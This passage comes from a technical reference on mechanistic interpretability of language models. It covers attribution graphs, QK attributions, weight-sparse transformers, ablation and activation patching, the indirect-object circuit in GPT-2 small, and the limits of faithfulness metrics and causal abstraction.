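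influence = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight from s to t is the sum over every route between them through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. Suppose s has an activation of 3 and writes in the direction (1, 2). A head carries this to t's position with an attention weight of 0.5 and leaves the direction unchanged, and t reads the direction (2, 1). The weight is 0.5 × (1×2 + 2×1) = 2, so the influence of s on t is 3 × 2 = 6. The influences on t add up to its total input, apart from constant terms, and t becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

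Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.4 of the input to the logit of "Austin", then "Texas" has an influence of 0.2 along this path. With A as the matrix of scaled connections, this formula adds up paths of every length:

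B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits. This removes roughly nine in ten nodes, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. They then group features by hand. In a prompt containing the word "Digital", for example, three features responded to different uses of "digital", but only the word's first letter mattered for completing an acronym.

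Step 7 is necessary because the transcoder could reproduce the model's output through a different computation. Setting features to zero often changes too little, so the researchers usually give them negative values. They also freeze the attention patterns, which nearly guarantees that the direct effect on the next feature will match the graph. The informative results are therefore the effects further along the path and on the model's answer.

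### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out the state first, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the features that promote capitals both feed into features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes two steps here, although it also uses a shortcut in parallel.

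Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also collected features for "California" from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

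The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento when California replaces Texas. The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. Some swaps with places other than US states required stronger changes, so the features for those places may fit the mechanism less well.

A graph can show an intermediate result without explaining the lookup that produced it. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found a path in the 18-layer model from features for Jordan to basketball, and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. One feature in the first layer already detected the pair "Michael Jordan". But the group of Jordan features also included some with unrelated uses, one of which responded more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

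### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a more complete check, because researchers can test a feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active at the equals sign. For "calc: 36+59=", they found parallel paths, including these two:

| | Approximate path | Ones-digit path |
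|---|---|---|
| Input | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Lookup | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Another path gives the sum with intermediate precision. The model therefore reaches 95 without using the method taught at school, which carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method. They point out that a model learns to add and to explain addition through different parts of its training.

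The lookup features are necessary because a single neuron or feature can't recognise a sum. Its input is a number that depends on a, plus a number that depends on b, plus a constant:

input(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c

So input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4). A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but then at least one of the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would also be positive. The lookup features are an intermediate step, and a later feature combines several of them.

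The researchers tested whether the paths were separate by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. This disrupted the ones-digit path but left most of the approximate path intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but the pattern didn't hold when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9. The model then answered 91, not 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6. The paths are separate, as the graph indicates, but the graph can't be used to predict exactly which wrong answer an intervention will produce.

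The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found something similar in individual neurons. Ameisen and colleagues report that Nikankin's group described arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", with some neurons responding to ranges or last digits of the inputs and others to those of the result. This agreement is reassuring because neurons are part of the original model, not a trained substitute. The transcoder analysis adds the lookup features and the connections between the heuristics.

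Feature labels can be wrong, even in arithmetic. When the researchers looked only at ordinary texts, they mistook the lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature meaning "the sum ends in 5". They discovered the mistake from the plots of all 10,000 sums, but no such complete test exists for a feature about refusing a request.

### Explaining where heads attend

An attribution graph uses the original attention patterns without explaining them. This is a serious gap when the answer depends on where a head attends. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why heads attended to that word.

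Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap with QK attributions. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual vector at each position as a sum of features. If the destination has features pᵢ with activations aᵢ, and the source has features rⱼ with activations bⱼ, then, apart from the usual scaling,

attention score = sum of aᵢ bⱼ · (pᵢᵀ W_QK rⱼ) over all pairs + bias and error terms

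Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs, so the researchers rank the terms and examine the largest.

They also need to know which heads carried the information in each connection. Between distant transcoder features, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, five layers allow 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, even before counting different positions. Kamath and colleagues therefore use autoencoder features at every layer, so each connection spans only one layer and its attention part is a simple sum over heads:

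contribution of a head = a_source · a_target · (v_target · W_OV v_source) × attention weight

The a's are activations and the v's are feature directions. The drawback is that influences through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

For "Aunt Sally", the attributions show a version of the induction mechanism in which the matching is less literal. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because a feature for first names at "Sally" matches one for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads record at "Sally" that the preceding word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", later heads match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

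To test this, the researchers changed only the inputs to the important heads' QK circuits. When they suppressed the features for the name of an aunt or uncle at "Sally", the model predicted other typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

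Several pairs of matching features can each raise the same attention score. If a prompt mentions an aunt called "Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", a feature for "Mary" matches one for the token after "Mary", while features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Describing these heads as attending to the word after "Mary" would be correct but incomplete.

A multiple-choice question shows what the older graphs missed. The model had to choose when the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The older graph traced the model's answer, "B", to the letter B in the list of options, which doesn't explain why the model chose that option. The QK attributions show that certain heads attend to option B because its tokens carry a "correct answer" feature, and that this effect is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening this feature at B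 and adding it to another option changed the model's choice.

The feature seems to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features from the question. But error terms hide most of the information arriving from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how the model recognised the correct answer.

When the model is asked whether bananas are yellow, one set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another set does so if they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries changed the model's answer from yes to no. The same heads also seem to help judge whether 18 + 5 = 23. For the banana question, the researchers had expected the model to retrieve the fruit's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

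QK attributions explain scores and not the final attention weights, so a researcher still has to find the important competing tokens by hand.

### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate predates QK attributions, and the published cases are all successes. Even in those cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

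Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with a transcoder, without error terms to correct the output, and measured how often the top predicted token stayed the same. With their largest transcoder, it did in 50% of cases, so the features alone often can't reproduce the model's prediction. This test is harder than ordinary text because it includes only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

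In a Haiku graph for a harmful request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and names it recognises suppress them.

Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to make features even more specific. Grouping features by hand helps, but the groups then depend partly on the researcher's judgement.

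A more basic problem is that training rewards a transcoder for matching outputs with few active features, not for following the model's steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes with true and false values and whose correct mechanism is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

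Suppose a model's first MLP computes "A and B", and its second combines the result with C to get "A and B and C". A faithful transcoder has two active features when all three are true. An unfaithful one could use a single first-layer feature for "A and B and C" that writes the outputs of both layers, and another for "A and B but not C" that writes only the first layer's output. It would match every output with at most one active feature, but its graph would omit the intermediate step, "A and B".

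Because this failure hides steps, it is a stronger reason to doubt that a shortcut in a graph is real than to doubt the step through Texas in the Dallas case. The swap to California also took place in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, averaged over 20 prompts. Predictions of a change's effects were fairly good one layer later but much worse after several layers.

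Readers can also infer the wrong role for a feature from its label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of informal results, describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green" in similar texts, were in similar layers and promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change the answer.

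The two features differed in the later features they connected to, a distinction the usual descriptions had missed. The feature that changed the answer led to features for naming colours, while its lookalike led to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the lookalike changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

Anthropic then tested whether a language model could use such connections to identify which of several similar features changes the answer to a prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in ten groups of three to five, each containing only one feature that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. It scored 0.446 when it also saw the tokens that each feature promotes, and 0.355 when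 it saw the connected features as well. In this test, the usual evidence for a feature's label was therefore hardly better than guessing for predicting the feature's effect, although ten groups are a very small sample.

### Training models that are easier to read

Another approach is to train a model whose own parts are easier to understand, so no substitute model is needed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models, similar to GPT-2, on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

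Each of the 20 test tasks was a simple choice between two next tokens. The circuit for a task was the smallest part of the model found to perform it well when the activations of everything else were replaced with their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

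In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
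3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and this raises the logit of the matching mark.

The circuit for closing nested lists also led to a successful prediction of errors. One head estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The circuit should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the complete model did make this mistake. So did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they may count brackets similarly.

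*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in such models have an understandable role, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that, according to Gao and colleagues, they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The team doesn't expect them to match the strongest models. It also hasn't scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. On harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other uses.

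They therefore also tried to explain an ordinary model using a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with linear maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary.

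Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, sacrificed much more capability for a model whose internal vectors can be plotted on a page. Their transformer has one layer, one head and a two-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and it reads at most eight tokens. After a plus sign, it must output the most recent even number, so "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +" should continue with 6.

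With 12 tokens and 8 positions, only 96 different vectors can enter the attention head, and the researchers plotted all of them. The query for a plus sign gives higher scores to even numbers than to odd ones, and to later positions than to earlier ones, so the plus sign attends mostly to the most recent even number. That number's value vector moves the plus sign's point into a region of the plane where the model predicts the same number.

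Even this explanation is incomplete, because Mahajne and Moldwin don't explain the MLP's 32 neurons one by one. The dimensions they list imply about 250 parameters, about 160 of them in the MLP. They treat the MLP and the final layer together as a map from points in the plane to predictions. They describe the result as near-complete interpretability of the attention and embedding pathway, based on a single training run. They say the approach wouldn't work for language, although two dimensions are enough for this task.

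## Testing an explanation and measuring what it covers

A real language model has too many internal vectors to plot, so researchers test an explanation by changing some of them and measuring what happens to the prediction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure. For the sentence about Mary and John, it is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Write a contrasting prompt that differs only in the information under study. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" has the same length and structure, but its answer is "John".
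3. Run the model and replace some internal value.
4. Compare the measure with its values in normal runs on the two prompts.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablation replaces a component's output so that later components can't use the information in it. The choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Suppose a component outputs 12 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 8 when it is the second, and it outputs 12 on the current prompt.

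| Ablation | Replacement | Change | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −12 | Does the model need this output at all? |
| Mean | 10, the average over both kinds of prompt | −2 | Does it need the part that varies between these prompts? |
| Resampling | 8, from a prompt with the other answer | −4 | Does the difference between the two prompts pass through here? |

Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which later components may rely on as a fixed offset. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a practical example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that had to pick the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and new ones. But giving the 12 selected neurons their values from other capital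 questions changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needs something these neurons supply, but there is no sign that it is information about the particular city.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend choosing the ablation to fit the claim. Zero ablation suits an explanation of why the model outputs a name at all, while mean ablation suits an explanation of only which name it chooses, given that it outputs one. Zero ablation can also push the model's activations far outside their normal range and make the results noisy.

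Activation patching is resampling with a carefully matched prompt, and it works in two directions. A researcher can put a value from the contrasting prompt into the original run to see whether the right answer depends on it, or put a value from the original prompt into the contrasting run to see whether it restores the answer. The causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL used the second direction. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can supply "Mary" by itself, replacing one head's value in the original run doesn't change the answer, but restoring one head's value in the contrasting run is enough to recover it.

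### The share recovered

To compare results across prompts and components, researchers convert them into a share:

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original (clean) prompt and −2.5 on the contrasting (corrupted) one, so the whole gap is 6. These are invented results for restoring one head at a time in the contrasting run:

| Head restored | Logit difference | Calculation | Share recovered |
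|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.5 + 2.5) ÷ 6 | 50% |
| B | 4.1 | (4.1 + 2.5) ÷ 6 | 110% |
| C | −3.1 | (−3.1 + 2.5) ÷ 6 | −10% |

Head A recovers half of the gap, which is enough to give "Mary" the higher logit again. Head B recovers more than the full gap, perhaps because other heads normally counteract its effect. The shares of several heads don't have to add up to 100%.

If the corrupted run favours neither name, its logit difference is about zero and the formula becomes patched ÷ clean. Wang and colleagues used this version, with contrasting sentences that had three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

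### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes everything that reads it. To test one connection, such as the one from head h to the query of a later head r, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the saved original outputs in all heads except h, which gets its output from the contrasting prompt. Record the query that r would now compute.
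3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only r's query with the recorded one. Let the model compute everything after it normally.
4. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

Step 2 blocks every route from h to r that passes through another head but leaves routes through MLPs open. If r is the final residual vector, the method measures how much h affects the logits through routes that bypass other heads.

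### The circuit for Mary and John

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. To find a circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They identified the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Attends | Role |
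|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Marks the second "John" as a repeat and records where the first one is |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Does the same, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last "to" to the second "John" | Makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
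| Name mover | 3 | From the last "to" to "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the last "to" to "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | From the last "to" to various names | Copies names if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The heads form a chain of compositions, in which S-inhibition heads read the marks at the second "John" through their values and write the result into the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched all four S-inhibition heads' connections to those queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The output of induction heads usually serves as a guess at the next token, but this circuit uses it as a pointer to a position.

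The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching these heads with outputs from altered sentences, and found that the results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. A name signal from unrelated names counts as 0. In the formula, position matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16.

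The circuit detects repeated names, so Wang and colleagues predicted that GPT-2 small would make more errors if both names were repeated. Testing this helps decide between the two rules from the start of this reference, "remove any name that occurs twice" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause". They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces the two people and the one in which John gives something away. The first rule then gives no answer, while the second still gives "Mary". GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" in 0.4% of passages. The model therefore relies on repeats, but it must also use other information, because it still preferred "Mary" in most of the passages that repeated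 both names.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. To measure faithfulness, they kept the 26 heads at the positions where the circuit uses them and replaced all other head outputs with averages. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the original value.

A faithful circuit can still be missing a part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly and is as small as possible. But if a researcher sets A to 0 when the input is 1, the full system still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the system under such interventions.

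The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. The Mary and John circuit still behaved like the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model must therefore have other ways to solve the task that the circuit doesn't include.

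The minimality test checks whether any heads are unnecessary. A head passed if the researchers could find a set of other heads such that, with that set already removed, removing the head as well changed the result. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so it scored better on faithfulness than the complete circuit, which was 0.46 away. But the smaller circuit did much worse when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them.

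The researchers left every MLP in place, so all these scores concern only heads. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore recovered the 87% with the help of 12 unexplained MLPs.

A single circuit may also be too coarse to explain how a model handles every sentence. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt in the task and found that the circuits fall into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small, the group depends strongly on which name comes first, while in Pythia-160M it depends on smaller changes in wording. The heads receive different signals in different groups, so an average over all the sentences can mix several mechanisms.

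### When later components compensate

The three name movers have the largest positive direct effect on the answer, but removing all of them lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues found that, after the removal, the backup name movers contributed more and the negative name movers lowered the logit for "Mary" less. One negative head raised it instead.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it prompts about facts and compared each layer's direct contribution to the leading token's logit with the effect of replacing that layer's output. In most layers, replacing the output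 lowered the logit less than the direct contribution would suggest. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less.

Suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". If the layer is ablated, a later attention layer adds 1.5 more than usual and an MLP subtracts 0.5 less, so the logit falls by only 1. Direct attribution gives 3 and ablation gives 1. Both are correct, because direct attribution measures only what the layer itself adds, while ablation also includes the changes in later layers.

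Some of this adjustment may be a normal part of the computation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write in unmodified runs. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two. Interventions showed that the reversal grows and shrinks with the previous layer's output, so if a researcher weakens a layer in such a model, the next layer will subtract less. The researchers didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

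If removing a head has little effect, the head may do nothing, or backup heads may be compensating for its loss. Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing the suspected backups as well, or by freezing later heads, as path patching does.

### How the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on the Mary and John circuit, changing one detail at a time. The score fell when they used values from single sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at all positions instead of only those where the circuit doesn't use them. It rose substantially when they cut individual connections between components instead of replacing whole outputs. Of these versions, cutting connections at specific positions fits the original claim best, but its median score was well over 100%.

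A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the logit difference falls from 4 to 2 on one prompt and rises from 1 to 1.5 on another. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 ÷ 2.5 = 70%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 150%, gives 100%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

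The scores also varied between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points and a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This is a serious weakness when the circuit is used to explain a single prediction.

Miller and colleagues also experimented on tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so the correct circuit should have been obvious. One program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its attention heads reads position information from the embedding. This information is the same for every prompt of the same length, so resampling leaves it intact and makes the connection look unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that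 used resampling, but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, so the methods appeared to miss connections. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

This experiment supports the paper's conclusion that a set of prompts alone doesn't define the best circuit. Faithfulness scores depend on the method used to compute them, but they aren't all arbitrary, because each measures something precise. Scores from different methods aren't comparable, though, so "87% faithful" means little unless the method is also given.

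### When a patch opens a dormant path

A patch can also change a vector along a single direction v and leave the rest alone. If b is the vector in the current run, a is the vector from another prompt, and v has length 1, then

patched = b + ((a − b) · v) v

Researchers use such patches to test whether v represents a feature, and some methods search for the direction that changes the output most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this search can go wrong.

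Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third, which is x. The output ignores the first value, the second is always zero, and only the third carries the signal. Let the input be 1, and patch from a run with input 5 along v = (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2:

patched = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had transferred the signal, but the third value is still 1. The patch used the difference in the first value, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. Replacing the first two values completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

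MLP layers have many directions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so it ignores changes along at least 2,304 dimensions. On the Mary and John task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%.

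Dormant paths may also explain why editing a fact works even in layers where tracing doesn't locate it. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to an edit like ROME's. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as facts about how a network represents information across several values. They also criticise the test that Makelov's team used, which removes the part of v that later weights ignore and checks whether the rest has the same effect. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction, (0, 0, 1), fails this test because the shortened direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

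The objection is right about the toy network, but for a broader reason than they give. By the same calculation, the misleading direction gives 2.6, so it does better than the correct one. If one rescales the shortened directions to length 1, as the reply says the original code does, both give 5 and pass. The test can't separate the two directions in either form. (A footnote in the reply expects rescaling to make the correct direction look worse, but it has the opposite effect.)

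Wu and colleagues also argue that Makelov's team failed to find any relevant structure in real models. The MLP directions the team found almost never made GPT-2 switch to the other name, with success rates between 0% and 4.2%. These low rates make the directions weak candidates for features, but the logit difference still changed by almost half. A researcher using only that measure could have mistaken the result for success.

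Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole component can warn of a misleading result, but it isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the direction Makelov's team considered genuine has a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. The team had supported that direction, which also encodes a name's position, with further experiments on its role in the circuit. Without such evidence, a successful patch shows only that a direction can control the output, not that the model normally uses it.

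### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria identify a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests that compare the effects of interventions in the network with those in the algorithm.

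Researchers can search small groups of neurons completely, but not a whole large model. Yavuz followed up on a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. In that demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered a Lion King riddle with "Scar" but switched to "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on similar questions that require an intermediate answer, such as Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer then became more likely than the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

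Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was unsure (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Values from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's lead by 85–92%, so part of the effect is general disruption that doesn't require any information about Simba.

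*Certified Circuits* (2026) finds the same problem with whole circuits. Replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and the paper proposes methods that guarantee more stable results. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains why it is so hard to prove that a circuit is minimal. Finding one circuit that works proves that its size is enough, but proving that no smaller circuit works requires ruling out every one of them. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of just three heads.

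Different circuits can support the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers who find different circuits could therefore agree on the mechanism and disagree only about which components to list. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own alternative circuits were interchangeable in function and found that they weren't, so researchers need to check in each case whether different circuits share a mechanism.

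Méloux and colleagues point to validating an explanation by several complementary criteria. In the example with nodes A and B, one more kind of intervention was enough to identify the complete circuit. This kind of redundancy is less of a problem than rival algorithms, because both partial circuits are correct and the full explanation includes both.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Testing whether a model implements a whole algorithm requires a map from the model's vectors to the algorithm's variables, such as "the repeated name". If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the model, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model. Wu and colleagues measure how well the two match by the share of interventions for which the algorithm correctly predicts the model's new output.

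*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there are no limits on the map. For example, if a vector still contains all the information in the prompt, a sufficiently powerful map could work out the repeated name from it even if the model never does. A perfect score would then be evidence only about the map.

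Most researchers allow only linear maps from a model's activations to the explanation's variables, because a linear map is too simple to do the computation itself. This keeps the test meaningful but assumes that models store features as directions. The test would miss a feature stored in another way, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. In practice, researchers should state the restriction they used and treat success with a simple map as stronger evidence than success with a complex one.

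### Features in untrained networks

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation method that scores as well on it as on a trained model can't be measuring what training produced. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem for automatic scores of sparse autoencoder features. One likely reason is that an untrained model's activations still contain information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, which are easy to label.

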